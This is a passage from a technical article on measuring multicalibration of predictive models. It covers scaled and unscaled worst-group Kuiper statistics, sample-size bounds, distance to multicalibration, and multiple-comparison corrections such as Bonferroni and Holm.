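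A second test used 134,094 households from all of California and 11 features. Recalibration lowered the full-population statistic, H₀, from 0.05665 to 0.00374, again below the average for a calibrated model. M fell from 0.05665 to 0.01738. Before recalibration, M equalled H₀, so the worst group was the whole population. Afterwards, the full population was at 1.3σ but the worst group was at 6.1σ, so checking only the full population would have missed that group.

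The unscaled maximum rose from 0.41 to 0.53, although all the other measures improved. If the predictions were calibrated, the groups that produced these values would average 0.20 and 0.19, so the observed values were about two and three times what chance typically produces. Guy and colleagues conclude that the unscaled maximum is mostly noise.

The comparison doesn't quite prove this. The value after recalibration is about 4.6σ, which has a p-value of 0.00002 under the large-sample formula, but that formula is unreliable for tiny groups. Ten cases with score 0.84 have about the same σ as this group, and H is at least 0.54 whenever three or fewer of them have the event. The probability of that is 0.0002, about ten times the formula's p-value. Among 1,000 separate groups like this, at least one would reach 0.54 in 19% of samples. Chance is therefore a plausible explanation, especially since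 survey weights make a few households count for more.

### Seventy-two configurations

Guy and colleagues also ran every combination of three models, six treatments of the scores and four prediction tasks. The models were logistic regression, a single decision tree and LightGBM. The treatments were no recalibration, isotonic regression, Platt scaling (which fits a logistic curve to the scores), and three versions of a method that repeatedly fits a new model with the old scores as an extra feature. Three tasks used the Orange County households, and the fourth was to predict which of 80,796 people on a charity's mailing list were "star donors".

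M ranged from 0.013 to 0.43, while the unscaled maximum was always between 0.23 and 0.61. For LightGBM on the star donors, M was 0.154 after Platt scaling and 0.015 after isotonic regression. The unscaled maxima were 0.44 and 0.42, so they barely distinguished a badly miscalibrated model from a much better one. Across all the configurations, the unscaled maximum was usually two or three times its average under calibration. (These ratios are rough, because the published tables sometimes give different averages for what appears to be the same run.)

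Isotonic regression had the lowest M in 8 of the 12 model-task pairs and was practically tied for lowest in another. Platt scaling raised M in all 12, which is strange because it fits an intercept that should keep the average score close to the event rate. These results are therefore weak evidence about Platt scaling in general. The three methods that refit a model gave nearly the same figures for most starting models, and many entries are identical, so the 72 configurations are not independent results.

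### What the cited theorem proves

Guy and colleagues write that earlier work proved the scaling essential. They refer to *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023), whose Theorem 5.7 is about training models, not measuring them.

A common definition of approximate multicalibration allows the same tolerance ε for every group S and every score interval v:

| E[ (Y − f(X)) · 1{f(X) in v, X in S} ] | ≤ ε

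The left side is an average over the whole population, so it is small for any small group. If a group makes up 1% of the population, it cannot exceed 0.01. With ε = 0.01, a model can satisfy the condition no matter how wrong it is about that group.

Theorem 5.7 uses a stricter condition, with ε√Pr(X in S) in place of ε. For the 1% group, the limit falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If all its members have scores in one interval, their average error can be at most 0.1. By the theorem, an algorithm can produce a model that satisfies this condition for every group, using a number of cases that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴. For the usual condition, the best algorithms known at the time needed about 1/ε³ cases, or about 1/ε² if the model may randomise its predictions.

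The scaling in M has the same form. Dividing both sides of the stricter condition by the group's share of the population shows that the error within the group is at most ε divided by the square root of that share. If M is below ε and groups have similar scores, about the same limit holds. But the theorem shows only that an algorithm can achieve such a guarantee, not that a metric without the scaling must fail.

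The two papers also use the square root for opposite purposes. Haghtalab and colleagues use it to give more protection to minority groups, which the usual definition can leave poorly calibrated. Guy and colleagues start from the error within each group and use the square root to reduce the influence of small groups. Their real support for using it comes from the null distribution of H and their experiments. Tax and colleagues cite the theorem more accurately, as a tighter bound that a model can achieve.

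### A definition that matches the metric

The paper on MCGrad, which Tax and colleagues presented as accepted at the KDD 2026 conference, turns the metric into a formal definition. A model is α-multicalibrated if, for every group h and every interval of scores g,

| E[ h(X) g(f(X)) (Y − f(X)) ] | ≤ α τₕ, where τₕ² = E[ h(X) f(X)(1 − f(X)) ]

Here h(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and g(f(X)) is 1 if the score is in the interval and 0 otherwise. The tolerance τₕ increases with the size of the group and is larger when scores are near 0.5. The matching metric is the multicalibration error, or MCE:

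MCE = maxₕ Hₕ/σₕ

This is M without the factor σ₀. On a sample of n cases, the model satisfies the definition exactly when MCE ≤ α√n. For a group with nₕ cases, the largest value of the left side over all intervals is (nₕ/n)Hₕ, and τₕ equals nₕσₕ/√n. Their ratio is Hₕ/(σₕ√n), and its largest value over all groups is MCE/√n.

Suppose the MCE is 5 for a sample of 10,000 cases with scores near 0.5. Then α is 0.05. If the errors within a group all have the same sign, the average error can be as large as 0.025 in the full population, 0.05 in a group with a quarter of the cases, and 0.25 in a group with 1%.

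The equivalence is exact for averages over the sample but not for the population. A perfectly calibrated model has α = 0 in the population, but in a large sample its MCE averages at least 1.6 and rises with the number of groups, so the α computed from that MCE is too large.

Like any standardised Kuiper statistic, the MCE of a miscalibrated model grows with sample size. In one comparison by Tax and colleagues, the MCE was 4.0 for a model of medical visits with 11,079 cases and 87 for a model of employment with 3.2 million. Multiplying by σ₀ gave almost equal values, 0.0265 and 0.0274. The largest data sets therefore dominate any average of the MCE over several data sets. The open-source package MCGrad outputs the value in σ units, the absolute value and the p-value separately.

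Tax and colleagues used the MCE to compare methods on 11 data sets, with a large collection of generated groups. MCGrad reduced it by 56% on average and isotonic regression by only 10%. With fewer than 15 named groups per data set, the reductions were 54% and 16%. Isotonic regression did well in Orange County, and sample size may explain much of the difference, because a method that learns separate corrections for many groups needs enough cases to learn them. In the comparison by Tax and colleagues, isotonic regression had the lowest MCE of all the methods on the smallest data set and fell far behind on the largest.

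### Other ways of weighting groups

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, take the maximum over groups without scaling. They use between 10 and 20 named groups per data set, such as "Seniors" or "Black Women", and compute the smooth ECE in each. The smooth ECE is roughly the ECE after averaging over neighbouring scores, and it differs from the smooth calibration error described earlier. They prefer a maximum to a weighted mean because a mean raises fairness concerns when groups differ in size or overlap.

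Noise is a smaller problem here than in the California test because there are so few groups, and none are generated groups of 10 cases. It can still hide small improvements when the worst group is small. Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times and found that, on tabular data, the algorithms did not improve the worst-group error of simple neural networks. That result could be partly due to the metric.

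The choice of metric can even reverse a comparison. On the medical-visits data, Tax and colleagues compared the original multicalibration algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues with isotonic regression, using the same named groups for both metrics:

| | MCE | Worst-group smooth ECE |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.28 | 0.082 |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 3.18 | 0.105 |
| Isotonic regression | 3.41 | 0.071 |

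The multicalibration algorithm improved the MCE slightly but worsened the smooth ECE, and isotonic regression did the opposite. The differences in MCE are so small that they could easily be due to chance, since the standardised Kuiper statistic of a single calibrated group has a standard deviation of about 0.48.

Theoretical work usually weights each group's error by its size. Jin, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*, describe the usual multicalibration metric as a worst-group binned ECE with such weights, and report the worst-group smooth ECE alongside it. Size weighting almost eliminates the noise from small groups, along with almost all of their influence on the metric. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that a group with a share below γ can never contribute more than γ. *Unified Approach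 for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) addresses this by reporting both a size-weighted error and a worst-group ECE that divides by the group's share.

A cruder solution is to set a minimum size. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* applies a multicalibration algorithm that ignores any combination of group and score interval with less than 0.1% of the sample. All other combinations must meet the same tolerance of 0.01. The rule is easy to explain, but it doesn't protect a group just below the limit.

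Proportional multicalibration, which La Cava, Lett and Wan proposed in 2023, adjusts for scores, not group sizes. According to Guy and colleagues, it weights each case by 1/f(X), so an error of 0.02 counts for much more at a score of 0.04 than at a score of 0.5. This makes sense for rare outcomes, where a small absolute error can mean that the risk is wrong by half. In the Kuiper statistic, however, these weights only shift emphasis towards the lower scores within a group, because the statistic divides by the group's total weight. If everyone in a group has a score of 0.04, the weights cancel and H stays the same.

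### Severe errors in small groups

The main objection to scaling by noise is that it can hide a severe error in a small group. Suppose 100,000 people have scores near 0.5, and the scores are wrong in three separate groups. Ignoring noise, the three ways of weighting give:

| Group | Error | Unscaled | Scaled by noise | Weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 50,000 people | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
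| B, 5,000 people | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| C, 50 people | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.009 | 0.0002 |

The worst group is C without scaling, B with noise scaling and A with size weighting. A minimum size of 0.1% would exclude C and select B. Yet the error in C is 5.7σ, so it is unlikely to be chance if someone named the group in advance. With 100 times as many people in each group, all the standardised values would be 10 times as large, so M would still come from B. The scaling was meant to deal with noise, but it still ranks small groups lower when there is hardly any noise left.

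Guy and colleagues accept that M gives little weight to severe errors in small groups, but reply that M is probably most informative when the groups are already fairly well calibrated. Users generally fix the largest problems first, and as they do, M comes from smaller groups. This happened in California, where M first came from the full population and, after recalibration, from a group within it.

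That works for someone who keeps fixing the model and measuring again, because C becomes the worst group once B and A are fixed. But someone who computes M only once, or who stops when it falls below 0.01, will not find C. Even when C determines M, the value is 0.009, which looks harmless although the scores of 50 people are wrong by 0.40.

The choice of weights therefore depends on whose errors matter most. Size weighting suits an operator who cares about the total error over all users, while noise scaling suits an engineer who has to decide what to fix next and does not want to act on chance fluctuations. Guy and colleagues say that a metric should ideally reflect how each group's calibration affects accuracy for the full population, which favours the operator and the engineer. For the people in C, the relevant error is the one in their own group. An unscaled maximum protects them most,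 provided their group is on the list and large enough to measure.

Anyone who reports M can reduce the conflict by also giving the worst group's size, Hₖ and σₖ, and listing the other groups with high standardised values. In the example, that list would include C, with an H of about 0.40 and a σ of 0.07.

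## How much data many groups need, and which definitions can be measured

A few features can define far more groups than we can measure well from one sample. Suppose we define a group by deciding, for each of d yes-or-no features, whether it must be present, must be absent or does not matter. This gives 3^d groups, which is 59,049 for 10 features and about 3.5 billion for 20. Each person belongs to 2^d of them, because a group that includes the person either requires their value of a feature or ignores that feature. The average group therefore contains a share (2/3)^d of the population. In a sample of 10,000 cases, that is about 173 cases for 10 features and 3 for 20.

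To measure a group with share g of the population as precisely as the whole population, we need 1/g times as many cases overall. If scores are near 0.5, it takes 2,500 cases to get the standard deviation of the mean residual down to 0.01. For a group with 1% of the population, that means a total sample of 250,000. These figures are for one group named in advance. Measuring all the groups at once takes more cases, but the required sample grows much more slowly than the number of groups.

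### Measuring every group at once

A sample gives uniform convergence if, with high probability, the measured error of every group is within some margin ε of its true error. Suppose each of N groups has at least m cases. For a single group, Hoeffding's inequality says that the mean residual misses its expected value by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2ε²m). The probability that at least one group misses is at most the sum of these probabilities, however much the groups overlap. Setting the sum equal to a permitted failure probability δ gives

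m = log(2N/δ) / (2ε²)

where log is the natural logarithm. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, one group needs about 740 cases, 1,000 groups need 2,120 each, and a million groups need 3,500 each. The number of groups matters so little because the probability of a large miss falls exponentially with the number of cases.

Calibration also requires accuracy at each score, which divides the groups further. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, divide the score range into intervals of width λ. They consider only groups with a share of at least γ, and within each group only intervals that contain at least a share ψ of its members. For one model and G groups, every measured gap is within ε of the true gap with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of cases n satisfies

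n ≥ 8/(ε²γψ) · log( 8G/(δλ) )

As an example, take the 59,049 groups from 10 features, ignore those with less than 1% of the population, and use ten score intervals, each with at least 10% of a group's members. With ε and δ both 0.05, the bound is 59 million cases. The table shows how it responds to one change at a time:

| Change | Cases required |
|---|---|
| None | 59 million |
| One group instead of 59,049 | 24 million |
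| 3.5 billion groups (20 features) | 94 million |
| Smallest group 0.1% instead of 1% | 590 million |
| 100 score intervals, each with at least 1% of a group | 660 million |
| ε = 0.01 instead of 0.05 | 1.5 billion |

Going from one group to 3.5 billion multiplies the requirement by four, while a smallest group one tenth the size multiplies it by ten.

The absolute sample sizes are very conservative. In the proof, bounding the errors in the mean score and the outcome rate separately multiplies the required number of cases by four, and ensuring that every combination of group and interval receives enough cases multiplies it by four again. The usual normal approximation, with the same allowance for 590,490 combinations, gives about 2.9 million cases. The smallest combination, with 0.1% of the population, would then contain about 2,900.

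Any bound on the required sample size must include these powers of ε, γ and ψ. The smallest combination contains a fraction γψ of the sample, and distinguishing a rate of 0.5 from a rate of 0.5 + ε takes about 1/ε² outcomes. Shabat and colleagues use this argument to prove a lower bound proportional to 1/(ε²γψ).

The bound also assumes that nobody used the same data to choose the model. If someone picked it from H candidates after seeing the sample, G in the formula becomes G × H. With a million candidates, the number of cases rises from 59 million to 103 million.

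The counting argument can still work for infinitely many groups if we count the different subsets they pick out in the sample. For example, the groups "everyone older than t", for every possible age t, pick out at most n + 1 subsets of a sample of n people. In general, a family with VC dimension D picks out at most (en/D)^D subsets of n cases, and the logarithm of this bound is D log(en/D). For groups defined by a range of ages and a range of incomes, D is 4. In a sample of 10,000, they pick out at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ subsets, and the logarithm of that number is about 35, compared with 11 for 59,049.

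Shabat and colleagues left infinite families of groups as an open problem. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) gives a bound for them. It uses a size-weighted error that adds up a group's gaps over all scores. For a model with m distinct scores, about (D + m)/ε² cases are enough to estimate the worst group's error to within ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of scores is added to D, not multiplied by it, because all the scores share one group. The sum of the absolute gaps equals the largest of 2^m signed sums, and the logarithm of 2^m is proportional to m.

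The 3^d groups from d features have VC dimension d. With 10 features, scores rounded to whole percentages and ε = 0.01, the bound is therefore on the order of a million cases. This is fewer than 59 million, but the error is weighted by group size, so a gap of 0.05 throughout a group with 1% of the population counts as only 0.0005. Measuring to that precision would take on the order of 400 million cases by this bound, which does not account for small groups also contributing less noise.

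Swap multicalibration is a stricter version that allows the worst group to differ from score to score. It requires about mD/ε² cases, so m and D are multiplied instead of added. In one of Okoroafor's examples, the ordinary error is 1/(4m) and the swap error is 1/4, because the error appears in each group at only one score.

### Producing a multicalibrated model

Much of the recent theory is about how many cases it takes to train a multicalibrated model, which is a different problem from measuring an existing one. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* settles how that number depends on the allowed error ε, for predicted probabilities and other means. To guarantee a size-weighted worst-group error of at most ε for every population, a learner needs about 1/ε³ cases, up to logarithmic factors. This holds when the number of groups may grow as fast as some fixed power of 1/ε. For ε = 0.01,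 the rate corresponds to a million cases. By the same error measure, the guarantee for the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues requires on the order of 1/ε⁷ cases.

If the number of groups stays fixed as ε shrinks, on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough. A collection of G groups divides the population into at most 2^G cells, each containing people who belong to exactly the same groups. A learner can predict the observed outcome rate in each cell. For calibration without groups, it can predict the overall outcome rate for everyone.

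The extra factor of 1/ε comes from populations in which the groups rule out such shortcuts. The proof uses roughly 1/ε kinds of people with steadily rising true rates. It constructs the groups so that any model whose scores are far from the true rates is miscalibrated on at least one of them, so the learner has to estimate each rate to within about ε. That takes about 1/ε² cases for each kind of person, or 1/ε³ in total. The number of groups has to grow as ε shrinks, but only as a power of log(1/ε).

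The first algorithm to reach this rate produced randomised predictions, so two identical patients could receive different scores. Fixing the random choices can make a calibrated model miscalibrated. Suppose half of the patients always have a disease and the other half never do. A model gives each sick patient a score of 2/3 with probability 2/3 and a score of 1/3 otherwise. It gives each healthy patient a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and a score of 2/3 otherwise. One third of the patients with score 1/3 are sick, as are two thirds of those with score 2/3, so the model is calibrated. But if the model must choose one of these two scores for all sick patients and one for all healthy patients, its ECE is at least 1/6.

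Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, solve this by estimating the outcome rates of frequently recurring cases and keeping their scores close to those estimates. Their model gives identical cases identical scores and needs about

(1/ε + log G)/ε²

cases. The logarithm of the number of groups is added to 1/ε, so for ε = 0.01 a million groups increase the total by only about 14%. Randomising does save data for a weaker requirement, under which a model must be calibrated overall but only needs a mean residual of zero in each group, according to *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (2026).

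Predicting more than a mean takes more data. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, study models that predict k related quantities, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's length of stay. For k of at least 2, such a model needs about 1/ε^(k+2) cases, again when the number of groups is at most a fixed power of 1/ε. Predicting the mean and the mean absolute deviation therefore takes about 1/ε⁴ cases, and predicting the mean, variance and skewness takes about 1/ε⁵. The hard populations contain a grid of about (1/ε)^k kinds of people, and each kind takes about 1/ε² cases.

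A model has to predict the quantities together because some cannot be multicalibrated alone. If half of the patients always stay one day and the other half always stay two, the variance is zero in each half but 0.25 overall. A model that predicts only the variance cannot be right for both halves and for the whole population. This problem does not arise for yes-or-no outcomes, where the probability determines the whole distribution, including the variance.

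These results do not establish how much data is needed to measure a given model. The lower bounds count the cases needed to learn unknown rates well enough to build a good model, whereas a tester only has to measure the model, which may be bad. A model that gives everybody a score of 0.5 has only one distinct score, so Okoroafor's bound for measuring it is about D/ε² cases, however complicated the true rates are. For a model with about 1/ε distinct scores, that bound grows to 1/ε³ + D/ε², but the lower bound Okoroafor proves is only of order √D/ε². Measuring error accurately does not imply that a good model exists, because uniform convergence can hold even when every candidate has a large error. Training and measuring also differ in computing time, since for some families of groups it is easier to train a multicalibrated model than to compute a given model's error.

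### Distance to the nearest multicalibrated model

So far, every measure has taken the groups one at a time. But a model can be nearly calibrated in each group and still need large changes to become calibrated in all of them at once. Derhake and colleagues compare two ways of extending the distance from calibration to many groups:

worst-group distance = max over groups S of P(S) · d_S(f)

distance to multicalibration = min over g of E | f(X) − g(X) |

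P(S) is the group's share of the population, and d_S(f) is the model's distance from calibration within S. In the second definition, g ranges over all models that are calibrated in every group. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) had introduced versions of this distance for forecasts made one after another.

Their main example has the same layout as the earlier one with three equally large blocks, two groups that share the middle block, and a score of 0.5 for everyone. The true rates are now:

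| Block | Groups | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | First | 0.8 |
| B | Both | 0.2 |
| C | Second | 0.8 + α |

The only two ways to calibrate a group of two blocks are to predict the pooled rate for both blocks or to predict each block's true rate.

Let α be 0.1. The first group's pooled rate is 0.5, which matches the model's score, so the model is calibrated there. The second group's pooled rate is 0.55, so raising its scores by 0.05 would calibrate it. That group is two thirds of the population, so the worst-group distance is two thirds of 0.05, or 0.033. But block B belongs to both groups and can't have a score of 0.5 in one and 0.55 in the other. The only model calibrated in both groups gives every block its true rate. This changes the blocks' scores by 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The distance to multicalibration is the average change, 0.333, which is ten times the worst-group distance.

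Derhake and colleagues prove that sometimes no smaller change improves the model substantially either. For example, let α be 0.12, so that the pooled rates are 0.50 and 0.56, and give the three blocks scores of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56. Block B's score is a compromise between the groups, and the worst-group distance is only 0.01. No small change to the scores reduces this distance. Halving it requires every score to be close to its true rate, which takes an average change of at least 0.32.

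A procedure that lowers the worst-group distance in small steps could therefore get stuck at the compromise. Existing multicalibration algorithms can still reach a low error because they need not stay near the original scores. The distance to multicalibration does not have this problem, because some small change to the model always lowers that distance unless it is already at its minimum.

The appropriate definition depends on the question. Someone who uses the scores within one group at a time only needs to know that the scores are nearly calibrated in each group. A developer deciding whether to adjust a model or replace it needs to know how much the scores must change to become calibrated.

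No finite sample is enough to estimate the distance to multicalibration reliably. For the earlier model that scores everyone 0.5, the pooled rates differ whenever α is positive, however small, and the distance is above 0.3. It drops to zero when α is exactly zero, because both pooled rates are then 0.5 and the model is multicalibrated.

Telling these populations apart requires detecting a tiny difference in one block's true rate. We can simulate a sample from each population so that any given case differs between the two samples with probability α/3. If α is one in a million, two samples of 10,000 cases are identical with probability 99.7%. A test would therefore almost always give the same answer for both, though the correct distances are 0 and 0.3. A larger sample does not solve the problem, because α could be even smaller.

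This impossibility is more basic than the one for ECE. The billion-case list required a model with continuous scores, and we could rule out the list by assuming that the outcome rate varies smoothly with the score. Here the model has a single score, and each group contains two thirds of the population. Derhake and colleagues show with a related example that adding the whole population and every group's complement to the collection does not help either.

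Allowing a tolerance changes where the jump occurs but doesn't remove it. Suppose we measure the distance from the original model to the nearest model with a worst-group distance of at most 0.01. If α is 0.12, the compromise scores of 0.50, 0.53 and 0.56 just qualify, and the distance is 0.03. If α is 0.121, no compromise qualifies, and the distance rises to about 0.3.

The worst-group distance has no jumps: if the true rates change by 0.001 on average, it changes by at most 0.001. This makes it stable enough to estimate, but it does not measure how much the model must change. The definition that measures exactly that cannot be estimated.

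### Two repairs and their cost

Derhake and colleagues propose two ways to remove the jump. The first, smoothing, uses the largest distance that any slight change to the true rates could produce, in the limit as the permitted change shrinks to zero. In the example with α = 0, an arbitrarily small change to one rate raises the distance to about 0.3, so the smoothed distance is 0.3. The model was multicalibrated only because two pooled rates happened to be equal, and the smoothed distance does not depend on that coincidence.

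The second repair also requires calibration on every intersection of groups. Block B is the intersection of the two groups, so its score must be 0.2. The scores of blocks A and C must then equal their true rates too, and the distance is again 0.3.

The two repairs give the same value if the groups together cover the population. They also equal the original distance for almost all true rates, because exact coincidences are rare. The proofs assume a finite, though possibly very large, number of kinds of people.

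Intersections make the distance easier to compute because calibration on all of them is equivalent to calibration in each cell, where a cell again contains the people who belong to exactly the same groups. Cells do not overlap, so we can correct each one without affecting the others:

repaired distance = Σ over cells J of P(J) · d_J(f)

This differs from the distance to the true probabilities. A model that gives everyone in a cell the cell's average rate is calibrated there, even if the cell contains many kinds of people with different rates.

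The drawback is the number of cells, which can reach 2^k − 1 with k groups. That is 1,023 for 10 groups and more than a million for 20. Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally common, and there is one group for each feature and one for people with none of them. Each of the 2^40 combinations is then its own cell. A model gives everyone a score of 0.5. In one population, everyone's true rate is 0.5. In another, the event always happens for a randomly chosen half of the combinations and never for the other half. The repaired distance is 0 in the first population and 0.5 in the second.

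The only way to tell them apart is to see the same combination more than once. In a sample of 10,000 people, the probability of any repeat is about 0.00005, and repeats become likely only at around a million people. Each additional pair of features doubles the sample size needed. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) finds a similar requirement that grows exponentially with the number of classes a model predicts, even without groups. Derhake and colleagues suggest that several outcomes for the same case could help, such as several doctors' readings of one X-ray, but leave this to future work.

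If there are only a few cells and none is very small, estimation becomes possible. For ℓ cells with a smallest share of γ, Derhake and colleagues give an estimate θ that satisfies

θ − ε ≤ repaired distance ≤ 4√(ℓθ) + √ε

with high probability, using about ℓ⁴/(ε²γ) cases, ignoring constants and a logarithm. With four equal cells and ε = 0.01, that is about 10 million cases, and with eight it is about 330 million. The range is also wide. Even if the estimate is zero, the distance could be as large as 0.1. Part of the difficulty exists with a single population, because scores and outcomes alone do not determine the distance from calibration, as *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) points out.

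The difficulty remains if calibration is replaced with multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement that the mean residual be zero in each group. Derhake and colleagues construct a model whose worst-group bias is small, but reducing that bias to a sixth of its size requires changing the model by far more than the bias itself. The required change grows exponentially with the number of groups, by a factor of about 1.27 per group, or more than 100 for 20 groups. If the true average in every group is known exactly, a linear program can compute the distance to the nearest multiaccurate model, but how to estimate that distance efficiently from a sample is an open question.

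With only a few groups, a tester can add the cells to the list of groups instead of measuring the distance. Three overlapping groups have at most seven cells, so a sample of 10,000 provides more than 1,400 cases per cell on average. In the three-block example, a third of such a sample would come from block B, where the score is 0.5 and the true rate is 0.2. That gap is about 35 standard deviations, although neither of the original groups shows any error when α is zero.

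## Correcting the worst-group result for multiple comparisons

Every group on the list is another chance to call a calibrated model miscalibrated. If a model is calibrated in 1,000 groups and we test each of them at the 5% level, 50 tests give a false alarm on average. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm among all the groups tested. For G independent tests at the 5% level, it is

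1 − 0.95^G

which is 40% for 10 groups, 92% for 50 and practically 100% for 1,000. Anyone who reports only the worst group is reporting the smallest of many p-values. A value below 0.05 then means little unless it allows for the number of groups.

### How much overlap helps

Overlapping groups share outcomes, so their false alarms tend to occur in the same samples. This lowers the chance of at least one false alarm. In the extreme case, 1,000 copies of the same group amount to a single test, and the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

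Partial overlap helps less than one might expect. Suppose a model is calibrated, its scores are near 0.5, and we test the mean residuals of two equally large groups at the 5% level. The correlation between the two mean residuals is the fraction of members that the groups have in common. In large samples, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

| Members in common | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
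| None | 9.8% |
| Half | 9.1% |
| 90% | 7.0% |
| 99% | 5.7% |
| All | 5.0% |

Sharing half of their members removes only about a seventh of the extra risk.

For groups of different sizes, the correlation is the number of shared cases divided by the geometric mean of the two sizes. The correlation is therefore close to zero for small groups defined by different features. If one group is defined by the values of four yes-or-no features and another by the values of four different ones, and all eight are independent and evenly split, each group contains a sixteenth of the population. Each shares a sixteenth of its members with the other, so the correlation is about 0.06.

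Wang (2026), in *ATHOS*, measured how overlap affects the critical value for 221 groups of patients from an HIV drug trial. The groups were all participants, the two levels of each of 11 features, and combinations of two such levels, excluding small groups. The overlap implied an average correlation of 0.27. To keep the familywise error rate of one-sided tests at 2.5%, a method that ignores the overlap requires a statistic of 3.69 standard deviations. Allowing for the overlap lowers this to 3.48, the critical value for about 100 independent tests.

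That effective number of tests can be close to the number of groups or far below it. In Wang's simulations with 50 groups, it was 46 when the variables that defined the groups were independent and 12 when their correlation was 0.9.

### MCGrad's unadjusted p-value

According to Meta's *Source code for mcgrad.metrics*, the MCGrad package reports the smallest p-value of any group as the p-value for the worst group, without adjusting for the number of groups. The authors acknowledge that this makes Type I errors more frequent, but they "expect any required adjustment to be small" because many groups overlap. They rejected Bonferroni's correction, described below, as too conservative because it could make the test miss real miscalibration.

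The package's default settings contradict this expectation. By default, the package forms groups from combinations of up to three features, with up to three values for each feature. With only three features, that gives up to 64 groups: the full population, 9 groups that fix one feature, 27 that fix two and 27 that fix all three. The last 27 do not overlap. If the model is calibrated, the chance that at least one of them has a p-value of 0.05 or less is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%, and including the other 37 groups cannot lower it.

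Tax and colleagues report results for more than 120 models on one of Meta's platforms. On average, someone who tested 120 perfectly calibrated models this way, using the unadjusted p-value, would wrongly judge at least 90 of them miscalibrated.

The uncorrected 5% threshold for the standardised Kuiper statistic H/σ is 2.50. For these 64 groups, the correct threshold is between 3.50, the value for 27 independent tests, and 3.73, the value for 64. Overlap between the groups therefore lowers the threshold by at most 0.23, and the correction still raises it by at least 1.00.

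The documentation also gives two thresholds above which the worst group's H/σ suggests miscalibration: 2 in the general description and 5 in the description of the individual output. A single calibrated group exceeds 2 with probability 0.18, and among 27 separate calibrated groups, at least one exceeds 2 in more than 99% of samples. The threshold of 2 also conflicts with the documentation's other criterion, a p-value below 0.05, which corresponds to a threshold of 2.5 for one group.

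A threshold of 5 is safe. A single group exceeds it with probability 0.0000023, so the chance that any of 1,000 groups does is at most about 0.002, however they overlap. The familywise error rate stays below 5% for up to about 20,000 groups. Users of the package can therefore rely on the value in σ units if they compare it with 5, but they should not interpret the p-value without correcting it. The package also provides every group's p-value, so they can apply any of the corrections below.

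### Bonferroni and Holm

Bonferroni's correction divides the significance level by the number of groups. With 1,000 groups and a familywise error rate of 5%, a group's result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.00005, which corresponds to a critical value of about 4.37 for H/σ. Equivalently, we can multiply each p-value by 1,000, cap it at 1, and compare this adjusted p-value with 0.05.

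The correction works for any pattern of overlap, because the probability of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities. It is nearly exact for separate groups, giving a familywise error rate of 4.9% with 1,000 independent tests. It is too conservative only when groups overlap heavily.

Holm's procedure, from 1979, controls the familywise error rate at the same level α as Bonferroni's correction, and it flags every group that Bonferroni's flags and sometimes more. We sort the p-values of the G groups from smallest to largest and compare the first with α/G. If it is at or below that limit, we flag the group and compare the next p-value with α/(G − 1), then α/(G − 2), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. Suppose α is 0.05 and four groups have p-values of 0.010, 0.014, 0.030 and 0.200. Bonferroni's correction compares every p-value with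 0.0125, so it flags only the first group. Holm's procedure also flags the second, because 0.014 is below the second limit of 0.0167, and stops at the third, because 0.030 is above 0.025.

To see why this is valid, suppose that G₀ of the groups are calibrated. Before the first false alarm, Holm's procedure has flagged only miscalibrated groups, so at least G₀ groups remain and the limit is at most α/G₀. The probability that any of the G₀ calibrated groups has a p-value of α/G₀ or less is at most α.

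With 1,000 groups, Holm's procedure usually improves only slightly on Bonferroni's. After 100 rejections, the critical value falls only from 4.37 to 4.35. Holm's procedure never changes the result for the worst group, because its first step is the same as Bonferroni's.

### Orange County after correction

In the Orange County study by Guy and colleagues, the worst of up to 1,000 groups had a ratio of 4.52 after recalibration. The p-value for a single group is about 0.000025, and Bonferroni's correction raises it to about 0.025. This is still below 0.05, so the model appears to be miscalibrated in at least one group.

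However, the result is no longer significant if the large-sample formula understates the true p-value by a little more than a factor of two. Groups could be as small as 10 households, and in the earlier example of ten cases with a score of 0.84, the formula's p-value was too small by a factor of about ten. An error of that size here would give an adjusted p-value of 0.25. The worst group is more likely to be small because the procedure reached it through a series of splits.

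Survey weights add to the uncertainty. A few heavily weighted households can easily dominate a small group, and Tygert's large-sample formula is then unreliable.

Overlap between groups, by contrast, lowers the adjusted p-value because it reduces the effective number of tests. If it reduced that number by the same proportion as in the HIV trial, to about 450, the adjusted p-value would be 0.011. Simulating the outcomes could determine the right adjustment, because it accounts for the size, weights and overlap of every group.

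The other results have a wider margin for such errors. Before recalibration, the worst group in Orange County was at 7.19σ, with an adjusted p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. In the larger test on all of California, the worst group after recalibration was at 6.1σ, with an adjusted p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

### Simulating the maximum

Instead of allowing for the worst possible pattern of overlap, we can simulate the actual one. The coin-tossing method for one group needs only a small change:

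1. Redraw the outcome of every case once, using its score as the probability of the event.
2. Compute H/σ for every group from these same redrawn outcomes, and record the largest value.
3. Repeat this N times.
4. For each group, count how many of the N maxima are at least as large as its real H/σ. The adjusted p-value is that count plus one, divided by N + 1.

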